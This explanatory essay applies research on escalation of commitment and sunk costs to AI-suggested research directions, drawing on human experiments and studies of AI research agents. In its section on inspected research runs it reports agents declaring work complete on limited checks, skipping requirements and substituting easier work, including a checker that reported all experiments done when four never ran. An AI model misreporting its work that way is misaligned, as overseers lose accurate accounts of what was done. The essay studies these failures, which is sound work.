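# Escalating Commitment to Flawed AI-Suggested Research Directions and How to Interrupt It

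## What escalation of commitment is and when persistence is a mistake

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing, when stopping or switching would be better. Organizational researchers have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in managers and students playing managers. Their standard example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding even though its commercial case had collapsed. People can also escalate their commitment to research projects, including those that start from an AI system's suggestion.

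Suppose a battery lab asks a language model why a coating keeps cracking, and the model suggests trace moisture. The team buys a dry chamber and rewrites its protocol. In week three, samples that were never exposed to moisture crack just as fast. Someone suspects the humidity sensor, so the team recalibrates it and is still pursuing the moisture explanation in week nine.

The team took a research direction from the model. A research direction is the question, hypothesis and general method that a project commits to, as opposed to any single experiment within it. The weeks already spent on it are a sunk cost, which is money, time or effort that no later choice can recover. Nothing in the story so far proves that the team made a mistake, since humidity sensors do fail.

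An AI system could also do this work without the team. A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and writes up research over many steps with little human input. It works from its context, which is the text a language model uses to produce its next output, including its own earlier work. The agent has no career to protect, but each time it picks a next step, its context may include three weeks of notes that assume moisture. Experiments are needed to tell whether this amounts to the human tendency to escalate commitment, and such experiments were done on people first.

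### Staw's investment experiment

In "Knee-deep in the Big Muddy" (1976), the organizational psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. The executive had $10 million of research money to give to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Participants then read how both divisions had done over the next five years and decided how to split another $20 million between the divisions.

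Staw varied two things. Half the participants made the first choice themselves, and the rest read that another executive had made it. Within each half, some learned that the chosen division had recovered while the other declined, and some learned the reverse. Those who chose for themselves also wrote their names on every page of the case materials, a step that Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, had to replace when they gave the task to a language model. The average sums that went to the previously chosen division were these:

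| | Chosen division declined | Chosen division recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Participant made the first choice | $13.07 million | $9.18 million |
| Someone else made it | $9.43 million | $8.35 million |

In the "declined" column, both groups saw a failing division, but one group gave it $3.6 million more, and nothing about the divisions explains the difference. The study can't show whether $13.07 million was too much, because the task has no correct answer and a struggling division might well need more research money. Staw measured an effect of responsibility, and inferring bad judgment from it assumes that responsibility should make no difference.

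This founding result is one of the field's less secure ones, at least as regards responsibility. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, tested only people who were responsible for the first choice and had received bad news about it, and found no escalation. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave Staw's scenario in Polish to 365 people, about one and a half times as many as in the original study. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. However, the study omitted a step in which participants justified their first choice in writing, and its only attention check was completion time. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this attempt as failed and one other, from 2022, as mixed. A preregistered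 repeat, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

### Theatre tickets and an unfinished plane

Separate research has tested the effect of sunk costs themselves. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) sold Ohio University Theater season tickets to the first 60 buyers at the normal price of $15, at $2 off, or at $7 off, in random order. They excluded six buyers who had come as couples and tracked ticket use with colour-coded stubs. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

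Everyone held the same tickets to the same plays, so the price already paid should not have mattered. The design is elegant, but the study is small, with fewer than 20 people in each group. The differences are significant at the 5 percent level only on one-tailed tests, and the overall analysis found no significant effect of price. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 discount, which is odd if people respond to how much they have already spent.

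The same paper's questionnaires found much larger effects. One asked students to imagine being president of an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90 percent complete, a rival started selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last tenth of the budget to finish the plane. Another group read that the company had spent nothing yet and that an employee proposed using the last $1 million to start building such a plane. Only 10 of those 60 students said yes.

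Knowing about sunk costs does not seem to help. In another questionnaire, students imagined they had already paid for two ski trips on the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, and expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. About a third of a class of economics students chose the $100 trip, although they had encountered the concept of sunk cost that semester. Students who had not studied economics chose it at about the same rate.

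### Why people go on

Staw explained escalation as self-justification. When a course of action goes badly, stopping means the person who chose it must admit the choice was wrong, which hurts anyone who thinks of themselves as competent. Investing more keeps open the chance that the choice will turn out right. If so, escalation should be greatest among people who made the original choice, which is the pattern in Staw's table.

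However, the standard design confounds responsibility with preference. People who choose a division usually do so because they think it is the better one, and they may go on thinking so. Wallis and Wallis make this point in *Descriptive Asymmetries In Evaluative vs Non-Evaluative Framing of The Dollar Auction*, following work by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. A participant who still believes in Industrial Products after five bad years may be stubborn, or may have read the original figures in a way that five years did not overturn, and in neither case do they have to be protecting their ego.

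The rival account rests on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's description of how people weigh risky options. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. To someone who has already lost a lot, losing a bit more would therefore feel only slightly worse, while getting back to the reference point would feel much better.

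A small calculation, adapted from an argument by the economist Richard Thaler that Arkes and Blumer set out, shows the mechanism. Suppose that losing *x* weeks of work hurts by √*x* units, and that a project needs nine more weeks, which hurt by 3 units, to produce a result worth 3 units. A team with no earlier losses is indifferent between starting and not starting. A team that has already lost 16 weeks, and still feels them as a loss, is at −√16 = −4 if it stops. If it continues, its total loss is 25 weeks, which hurts by 5 units, and the result is worth 3, for a total of −2. Continuing looks better by 2 units, though both teams face the same nine weeks of work for the same result.

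That calculation does not depend on who chose the project. Glen Whyte therefore argued in 1986 that bad news alone should turn the decision into a choice between losses and make people take risks. His 1993 experiments with individuals and groups supported this, since people escalated even when they were not personally responsible for the earlier spending, though less strongly than when they were. Arkes and Blumer found a similar result when they told the story of the plane about a fictional "Acme Airline Company" instead of the reader's own. In that version, 37 of 58 students still voted to finish the plane, compared with 2 of 37 when Acme had spent nothing. Most of the effect remains without personal responsibility, but responsibility adds to it, since 85 percent voted to finish the plane when the company was their own and 64 percent when it was Acme.

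Arkes and Blumer preferred a simpler motive, the wish not to look wasteful, but that cannot be the whole explanation either. In the experiments reported in *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people persisted more after investing effort even when stopping would waste nothing, and they also persisted more when a partner had invested the effort.

The radar-proof plane was also 90 percent complete, and a nearly finished project can attract money for reasons unrelated to what has already been spent on it. This is partly sensible, because such a project is cheap to finish. Arkes and Blumer partly addressed this problem by running a version in which the new plane would cost $10 million, like the old one. Support stayed at 10 of 60. But the groups still differed in future cost as well as past spending, since one could get a complete plane for $1 million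 more and the other needed $10 million. No version let a company that had spent nothing get a $10 million plane by paying only the last $1 million. When Conlon and Garland varied completion and past spending separately in 1993, completion accounted for most of the effect.

### Four groups of causes, and how large the effect is

Staw and Jerry Ross sorted the causes of escalation into four groups, and most later research uses these groups. Project causes are features of the project itself, such as its expected payoff, remaining cost and nearness to completion. Psychological causes include self-justification and loss framing. Social causes concern the decision-maker's standing with other people. For example, the battery team's leader may have announced the moisture idea at a conference. Organizational causes include slow communication, internal politics and inertia, as when a grant pays only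 for the dry chamber.

Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles used this grouping in a 2012 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the essayist Gwern Branwen interprets their results as showing that the term "escalation" covers several behaviours, some more rational than others. They range from protecting one's image, through conflicts of interest between managers and owners, to a lack of information or alternatives.

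The evidence is firmer for the effect of past spending alone. In *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) pooled 100 effect sizes and found that higher sunk costs moved decisions by 0.50 standard deviations on average, conventionally a medium-sized effect. For decisions about whether to keep funding an unfinished project, the kind that matters in research, the effect was 0.44 (95 percent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.62). This effect was larger when there was a long delay between the first investment and the next, whereas delay reduced the effect for goods already paid for, like the theatre tickets.

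Results vary widely around the average, and some of the most realistic studies found no effect. Friedman and colleagues built a computer treasure hunt in which players paid to sail to an island and then chose how long to dig; most players ignored what the voyage had cost. In a large field experiment in Zambia, Ashraf and colleagues sold households a water purifier at varying prices, and those who had paid more did not use it more. Most of the pooled studies used hypothetical scenarios, so 0.44 is best read as an estimate of what people say they would do.

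### The forward-looking benchmark

The usual standard for judging whether persistence is a mistake comes from economics. Let *B* be the expected future benefit of continuing, *C* the expected future cost, and *A* the net value of the best alternative use of the same resources, after switching costs. Continuing is justified only if *B* − *C* is greater than both zero and *A*. Past spending doesn't affect the comparison because it would be subtracted equally from every option.

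Suppose the battery team values a confirmed explanation of the cracking at 30 weeks of work and needs five more weeks to get one. If the bad result leaves a 10 percent chance that moisture is to blame, the expected benefit is three weeks of work, less than the five required, and the team should stop. If the sensor really was doubtful and the chance is still 40 percent, the expected benefit is 12 weeks, for a net gain of seven, and the team should continue unless another idea promises a larger net gain. The three weeks the team has already spent are the same in both cases, so they don't affect the decision.

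Failure does not prove escalation, because a direction with a 40 percent chance of success can be worth pursuing and will still fail more often than not. By the same benchmark, quitting a good direction is as much a mistake as staying with a bad one. De-escalation means reducing, redirecting or ending investment in a failing course of action, so it is an improvement only when the course is in fact failing.

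### Is honouring sunk costs irrational?

Under the benchmark, past costs are irrelevant, but past events can still be evidence about what will happen next. A good deal of apparent sunk-cost behaviour may be a reasonable response to that evidence. Northcraft and Wolf made this point in 1984 with the example of people waiting for a bus. The longer they have waited, the sooner the bus is likely to come, so continuing to wait can be sensible.

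McAfee and colleagues generalized this in a 2007 paper that *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes at length. In their model, the decision to continue depends on the hazard, the chance that the next unit of investment completes the project given that it is still unfinished. Suppose success is worth 100 units and each week costs 5. Another week is then worth its cost if the hazard is above 5 percent, so whether to continue after a failure depends on how that failure changes the hazard.

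A team looking for one faulty part among 20, testing one a week, has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it in the first week. After ten failures the chance for the next week is 1 in 10, so past effort is a real reason to continue. The opposite happens with a hypothesis that has a 50 percent chance of being true and, if true, a 20 percent chance each week of yielding a decisive result. The chance of a result in the first week is 10 percent, but each week without one makes the hypothesis less likely. The weekly chance falls to 6.8 percent after three such weeks and 4.9 percent after five, when the team should stop. Continuing past that point would be a mistake, but so would stopping after two weeks. The amount already invested carries no information only if the weekly chance of success, given no success so far, is exactly constant.

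Much of the difficulty is that a research direction can look like either case to the people working on it. The battery team may think its nineteen tests have each eliminated a part, when all of them tested the same false idea.

A large loss can also be a reason for patience, because it can show that a project's returns vary more than anyone thought. That variation raises the option value of keeping the project open, provided one can still drop it later. Switching also has a downside. Branwen imagines a program that never commits the sunk-cost fallacy but never finishes anything, because it overrates new projects and always moves to the most promising one.

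Concern for reputation is harder to classify as a good or bad reason to persist. A scientist who abandons projects may look unreliable, so persisting can benefit the scientist while harming the laboratory. Branwen interprets Concorde this way, arguing that the politicians and officials involved had their own reasons to continue at each point. Those reasons may mean the individuals weren't irrational, but they don't justify the project. Whoever funds the work bears the same loss whether a bias or an incentive caused it.

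Arkes and Blumer accepted the bus argument for some cases, including their own airline scenario, but denied that it covers the theatre-goers, who were not waiting for anything. An experiment can settle the matter by varying how much people have spent while holding fixed everything they could learn from the spending and any effect it could have on their situation.

*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) tested for the effect with lotteries. Online workers counted letters in blocks of Latin text, and those who did well earned a 10 percent chance of $10. They then got an unexpected offer to swap it for a 20 percent chance of $10. Waiting would have taught them nothing and preserved no later option, but 23 percent of 268 people kept the worse lottery. Because some people cling to whatever they own, a second group of 197 received the same lottery without working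 for it, and 7 percent of them kept it. The difference, about 16 percentage points, is an estimate of the effect of having worked for the lottery. The comparison is imperfect because only successful counters got to choose in the first group, but it is hard to find a good reason for keeping half the chance of the same prize.

Ronayne and colleagues also distinguish the sunk-cost *effect* from the sunk-cost *fallacy*, which most writers conflate. A person shows the effect if past spending makes them more likely to choose an option whose value it has not changed. They commit the fallacy if they also wrongly believe that the option is the better one. Arkes and Blumer had found a hint of the fallacy. Students whose imaginary company had already paid for most of the plane put its chance of financial success at 41 percent, compared with 34 percent among those whose company had spent nothing. Arkes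 and Blumer could not tell whether the belief influenced the decision or the decision influenced the belief.

The bias appears in a minority of people under controlled conditions, and its size elsewhere is uncertain. It can also reverse. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which participants honoured sunk costs in hypothetical scenarios, but the same participants invested less after spending more when they made actual choices.

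The battery team can apply a similar test by asking what a competent stranger would do with the same data, the same chamber and the same doubts about the sensor. If the stranger would also carry on, the weeks already spent are not what keeps the team going. The stranger would need to know what the team found in those weeks but not how many there were, because past spending can sway even an outsider. Most of the students who judged Acme's plane voted to finish it, though they had spent nothing on it themselves. Some remedies for escalation similarly hand the decision to an outsider.

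## How an early AI error spreads through a project

By week nine, one sentence from a language model has shaped the battery team's equipment, samples and statistics. Suppose that sentence was wrong, and the coating cracks because the lab cools it too fast after curing, with moisture playing no part. This example is invented, but each step in it is ordinary. The table shows how the mistake spreads through the project.

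| Step | What the moisture idea settles | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The team will test moisture, and cooling is not on the list | An hour's discussion |
| Choice of data | The team varies humidity and does not record how fast each sample cools | Weeks of making new samples |
| Measure | The team counts cracks at the coating's edges, where water would get in | Examining every sample again, if the lab kept them |
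| Analysis | The team treats samples that cracked while the sensor read "dry" as sensor faults | New statistics, and an argument over each excluded sample |
| Write-up | The paper reports that humid samples crack more | A public correction, and repairs to whatever other labs built on it |

The analysis step does the most damage because it turns neutral data into support. Say the team tests 20 dry samples and 20 humid ones, and half of each group cracks, so moisture makes no difference. But the team is sure that moisture causes cracking, so it assumes the sensor was wrong about the ten dry samples that cracked and drops them. Now none of the ten remaining dry samples has cracked, compared with 10 of the 20 humid ones, and the paper can report a strong effect without anyone having acted in bad faith.

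The flaw becomes harder to see because people pass on the result of each step without the reasons behind it. The technician who counts cracks is told to look at the edges, but not that this instruction depends on a guess about water. Someone reading the finished paper sees only a difference between two groups and a line about excluded samples.

The flaw also becomes harder to undo, for reasons that go beyond sunk costs. Switching direction would take weeks of making new samples and recording their cooling, and the forward-looking benchmark counts that time because it still lies ahead. The time needed grows as the project goes on, so by week nine the team may have a sound reason, absent in week one, to stay with a poor direction.

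### Errors that later steps expose and errors that they hide

Many early mistakes are fixed quickly. A query with the wrong column name, for example, fails at once, and the programmer corrects it. Other mistakes last because they don't cause a failure. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that builds a table without the filter that removes deleted records. All later analyses use that table, and their queries run without errors but return totals that are too high.

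The difference is whether a later step brings in information that the mistake did not shape. With the missing filter, no step does, because all the later analyses start from the same table. The battery team did get such information in week three, when samples that had never been exposed to moisture cracked just as fast. The exclusion rule then hid the error again by letting the team discard the results that contradicted it.

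Hidden errors of this kind are common when agents analyse data over many turns. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) found that problems specific to long tasks caused between 52 percent (for GPT-5.4) and 69 percent (for Kimi K2.6) of agents' wrong answers. The largest group was cascade errors, in which the agent does the current step correctly but starts from a wrong intermediate result, so a reviewer who checked only that step would pass it.

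Finding the first error is even harder. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested language models as judges of other agents' work. On the longest quarter of runs, the models' accuracy fell more at finding the first error than at judging individual steps.

Errors are hard to expose in research because evidence about a hypothesis arrives rarely and late. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, contrast this with programming, where a test passes or fails within seconds. They describe an agent that files paper after paper without changing its hypothesis. Their position paper has no data on how often this happens.

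### An illustrative calculation

Whether an early flaw survives depends heavily on whether people keep looking for errors. Suppose a hypothetical project has ten steps, and at each one there is a 30 percent chance that someone notices the flaw. The flaw has a 70 percent chance of getting past one step, but only about a 3 percent chance (0.7¹⁰) of getting past all ten.

Now suppose the chance of noticing the flaw starts at 30 percent and halves at each later step, because people take the earlier work as settled. The probability that the flaw survives all ten steps is 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.925 × …, or about 51 percent. More than four-fifths of the flaws that are caught are caught in the first two steps. Another hundred steps would still leave the probability of survival at about 51 percent.

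If the chance of noticing a flaw fell by only a tenth at each step, instead of by half, about 11 percent of flaws would survive. So the result depends mostly on how quickly scrutiny fades, and much less on the number of steps.

The closest measurements come from agents doing office work. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,403 errors that agents made while using desktop programs and websites. Without help, the agents corrected 54.8 percent of the errors in desktop tasks and 32.8 percent of those in web tasks. Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps after the error on the desktop and three on the web, although one took 78 steps.

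That looks like the halving case, in which an error that survives the first few steps will probably stay. But the same pattern could appear without any loss of attention, if people catch the obvious errors first and the nearly invisible ones remain. The data can't show which explanation is right. Research errors such as a wrong hypothesis probably last longer than a click on the wrong field, which shows up on the screen almost immediately.

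Agents did no better when they recovered from some of their errors than when they recovered from none. They completed the task in 18.0 percent of runs with partial recovery and 20.6 percent of runs with no recovery, compared with 60.0 percent of runs with full recovery. This is only a correlation, since harder tasks may produce both more lasting errors and more failures, but it fits the idea that a single uncorrected error can make a project fail.

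Newer models recover from their errors more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9 percent of its errors on desktop tasks, compared with 45.6 percent for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the worst flaws may not be disappearing. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are especially bad at correcting without help. If so, the errors left in a strong model's work would be the kind that later steps hide.

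### Models that repeat their own mistakes

When an agent works alone, its earlier mistakes stay in the context it uses to produce the next step. This could make new mistakes more likely, on top of any damage from the old ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task that separates the two effects. They gave models a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model did the addition properly, even when the total it started from was wrong.

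If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects itself, it completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ᵗ. It has a 50 percent chance of completing about ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps without a mistake, which is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent. Small gains in accuracy therefore make error-free runs much longer.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but in the experiment accuracy fell. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, was almost perfect on the first addition, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' histories and inserted wrong answers at a chosen rate. The models did worse at turn 100 when their histories contained more wrong answers. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free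 history, but they also got worse as errors increased.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to produce likely continuations of a text, since the likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. But the "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers.

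*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that language models perform worse when a wrong answer is left uncorrected in the conversation. The researchers inserted the wrong answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped by 38 percent in mathematics and 40 percent in coding. The coding problems were ones that the model had already failed once, so the 40 percent figure describes hard problems. In tests on smaller models, increasing the number of repeated mistakes from one to five lowered performance by at least another 14 percent.

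*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) names in its title the problem with simply deleting the mistakes from the agent's record. The experiments on self-conditioning used invented histories with no outside world. A working agent's mistake has usually changed something, such as a file or a database, and deleting the record doesn't undo the change. An agent on the battery project could lose every note about moisture and still have a data set with no cooling rates.

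### Answers that come before the facts

A direction can also go wrong because a model commits too soon. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions across several messages. In one example, a simulated user first asks how long a boy will take to get ready for a snowball fight. The user says only in later messages how many snowballs the boy needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt.

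Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, the models performed 39 percent worse when they got an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they got the original in a single message. Rewording the instruction did not cause the drop, because models that got all the pieces in one list reached 95 percent of their normal performance. The models tended to answer early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep relying on that first answer after the facts had arrived. When the pieces came over several messages, the models' best attempts were only 16 percent worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

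One variant resembles the battery team's position in week three, when the decisive information had arrived. The user restated everything in a single message at the end of the conversation, which raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the same information at the start of a new conversation, so the 14-point difference comes from what the earlier conversation already contained.

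Reasoning did not help in the conversations, where OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models. This seems to conflict with the result for Qwen3's thinking versions, but the difference between the tasks may explain it. In the running total, a model can ignore its old answers and redo the sum from numbers it still has. In the conversations, a model can confuse assumptions in its old answers with what the user asked for, and Laban and colleagues found that longer answers tend to contain more of these assumptions. "The cause is moisture" is an assumption of this kind, so the conversation result is probably the better guide for research directions.

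Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models fail because they misunderstand what the user wants, not because they can't do the task. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, treated it as a training problem and restored models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to between 92 and 100 percent of their single-message performance. They add that even frontier models still do worse in multi-turn conversation.

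The most direct follow-up on newer models suggests that keeping a model's earlier replies in the conversation does limited harm on average. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, after replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

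The harm was concentrated in a few replies. Li and colleagues picked 237 conversations that had gone badly and blanked one reply at a time. In 63.7 percent of the conversations, blanking at least one of the replies improved the result, though most blankings changed nothing. That percentage is somewhat inflated, because each conversation got several chances to improve and a rerun can succeed by luck. In a check on one small model, Qwen3-14B, blanking replies improved results more than rerunning alone did.

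None of these conversations tests what happens when new evidence contradicts an earlier answer. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) comes closer, because its simulated users revise their requests. Frontier models did worse in these conversations than when they got the revised request in one message, and in longer conversations the drop in performance could persist or grow.

### What inspected research runs contained

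In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on actual research. They asked scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished follow-ups to the scientists' own papers. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, with no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers could relaunch it up to five times to review and improve its work.

None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper did not match its code or its numbers did not match the logs. The standard was strict, since one failed item was enough to fail a paper. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, was also the best-scoring agent, and 11 of its own 15 papers passed the integrity check. Six of the nine agents had no papers that passed.

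Lee and colleagues read a random sample of 64 runs to find out what had gone wrong. (They give the pool here as 105 runs, although the study has 135.) In 58 of the 64, the agent accepted a limited check as proof that the work was complete, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, it recognized that it had missed a requirement and carried on without fixing it. In 21, it replaced the required work with something smaller or easier. Many runs showed more than one of these problems.

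A later step can hide an earlier error. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each. The program it wrote to launch the experiments included those families at only one setting, so four planned experiments never ran. The agent then wrote a second program to check that everything had finished. Because this program took its list of experiments from the launch program, it reported 41 out of 41 complete, although the original plan had 45.

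In later reviews the agent relied on the checker's report. More reviews did not help, because each one used a list with the same four gaps. In the calculation above, the chance of noticing the flaw fell to almost zero as soon as the checker existed. Comparing the list with the original plan at any point would have exposed the flaw.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's new method beat the older one on one division of the data but lost to it on the full data set. It also missed its efficiency target and did worse on all three materials used to test whether it transferred. The agent acknowledged these failures and, after substantial attempts to improve the method, wrote a paper around them. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to backtrack, that is, to return to an earlier decision and choose a different option. The agent also gave up on the goal. Whether it did so too early depends on what resources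 another approach would have required and how likely it was to work, which the count of 34 does not take into account.

Across different papers by the same agent, Lee and colleagues also found almost no relation between how long a run took and how many of the scientists' conditions it met. This may be because harder problems take longer, but the result gives no evidence that agents find their early mistakes by working longer.

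Scientists supplied the research directions in this study, so the errors that spread arose when agents carried them out. The study shows that agents can build a whole paper on an early error, but it can't show how often they build one on a bad idea from another AI system. No human researchers attempted the same tasks for comparison.

### Flaws that appear only after the work is done

The best evidence on the ideas themselves comes from an experiment with human researchers. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang recruited 43 language technology researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either a human expert or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

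When reviewers saw only the written proposals, they scored the AI ideas higher than the human ones. After the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure (novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality). This closed the gap, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures. In Lee and colleagues' summary, the apparent novelty of AI ideas largely disappears in execution.

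The ideas came from a 2024 system, and current models may propose better ones. The study also covers only one field, in which a project takes weeks and needs no laboratory. But experts of the kind a lab would ask for advice could not tell from the proposals which ideas would disappoint, and finding out took more than 4,300 hours of work.

Thinking harder at the start of a project may not prevent an early error. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices from long tasks, where the consequences of each option emerged later. The models chose well less often when the consequences were further ahead. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting changed GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by −0.2 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by +2.2. The models reasoned longest about the hardest choices and still got them wrong most often, probably because the evidence needed to decide them did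 not exist yet.

Part of what a team spends on an AI system's idea therefore goes toward finding out whether the idea is any good, and teams can't avoid spending something on ideas that fail. How much they spend depends on when they run the test that could prove the idea wrong. The battery team could have put dry samples through the process in the first week, before it bought the chamber.

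## Does it matter who proposed the direction?

A language model suggested the moisture idea, which may affect how easily the battery team can give it up. Suppose two teams have the same hypothesis, bad result in week three, time already spent and prospects. The first team thought of moisture itself, and the second got the idea from a model. By the forward-looking benchmark, both should make the same decision. This section is about whether the second team will in practice quit sooner than the first, later or at the same time.

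There is a good argument that a team will quit an AI-suggested direction sooner than one of its own. Staw's participants gave a failing division more money when they had chosen it themselves, as self-justification predicts, though the result has replicated poorly. If the moisture idea turns out to be wrong, the team can say the model was wrong, and nobody has to feel incompetent. People may also be less attached to an idea they did not think of.

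The opposite argument is that, in Staw's terms, the team made the decision, wherever the idea came from. It chose to act on the suggestion and reorganized its work around it, and its leader may have defended the idea in public. It is also possible that people respond to what has been invested in a project regardless of who started it, in which case the source makes no difference.

If an AI's ideas are easier to drop, that would help when the idea is bad and hurt when it is good.

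### Choosing an idea without having thought of it

The experiments in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) come close to this question, using poker hands and real money. In one, 49 people played 150 hands against a computer. A first bet cost 50 points and revealed another card, and a second bet cost 100. The participant made the first bet in a third of the hands, a program that bet only when the odds were good made it in another third, and a program that bet at random made it in the rest. Participants knew which program had made the bet, and they always decided on the second bet themselves.

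Unlike Staw's task, this one has a correct answer. A player who stops before the second bet keeps 100 points. A player who bets again has 300 points after a win and none after a loss, so, ignoring rare ties, the second bet is worth making if the chance of losing is below two-thirds. Once the cards are on the table, who placed the first bet doesn't affect the correct choice.

Participants acted as if it mattered who made the first bet. At the same chance of losing, they bet again most often when they had made the first bet themselves, less often when the good program had made it, and least often when the random program had. For hands they had not favoured beforehand, the odds of a second bet were about 1.7 times as high after the good program's bet as after the random program's, and 5.9 times as high after their own bet as after the random program's. An online repeat with 80 people found the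 same order with smaller differences.

Participants stayed in too many bad hands that they had started themselves and dropped too many good hands that a program had started. Having less of a stake in the first decision made them quicker to quit but no better at judging when to.

However, the programs placed their bets without the player's approval. A researcher can accept or ignore a language model's suggestion, which seems closer to placing the first bet oneself. The experiment had no condition in which a program recommended a bet and the player decided, so it can't show how people treat advice they have accepted.

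People who accept advice usually find it convincing, and this may matter more than responsibility for the choice. In two experiments, *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) found that people who agreed with a first choice they had not made persisted about as much as people who had made it. The poker experiments did find an effect of responsibility on top of preference, but they measured preference with a yes-or-no question, which can't capture how much someone liked a hand. This disagreement matters little for the battery team, which both chose the moisture idea and presumably believed it.

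Responsibility may also change how people read new evidence. Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that people responsible for a failing choice looked for the same kinds of information as everyone else, but evaluated it with a bias towards reinvesting.

### When an AI's idea starts to feel like one's own

Psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine", can differ from authorship. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes research by Wasi and colleagues in which people were willing to claim authorship of AI-generated content they did not feel they owned. A scientist could likewise put their name to a model's hypothesis yet feel little attachment to it.

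People tend to feel less ownership of what an AI produces. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), participants felt less ownership of goals written by a language model, and people who felt less ownership at the outset were less likely to start acting on their goals. The loss of ownership was greatest among people with little confidence in their abilities. This supports the prediction that AI ideas are easier to drop, but it also suggests people may neglect good ones. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) raises this concern about innovation, where people need motivation to put an idea into practice.

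Feelings of ownership can grow, though. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) lists three sources of ownership: a sense of control over the thing, close knowledge of it, and putting something of oneself into it. It cites a study by Draxler and colleagues in which people felt more ownership of AI-generated text when they had more influence over it, but not when the text was personalized for them. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) similarly describes people feeling more ownership of AI-written stories when they had written longer prompts, and of a text when they had worked the AI's suggestions into it by hand.

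By week nine, the battery team has all three sources of ownership: it decides which experiments to run, knows the chamber's quirks and has put in two months of work. If people come to feel ownership of hypotheses as they do of texts, the team will have lost much of its initial detachment by then. This is an inference, because these studies looked at stories, messages and goals, which take far less work than a research direction.

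### Costs that someone else paid

A team that felt no responsibility for the moisture idea might still hate to waste what had gone into it. In *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (2018), the psychologist Christopher Olivola reported eight experiments, with 6,076 participants in total, showing that people stick with a choice because of past investments even when someone else made them.

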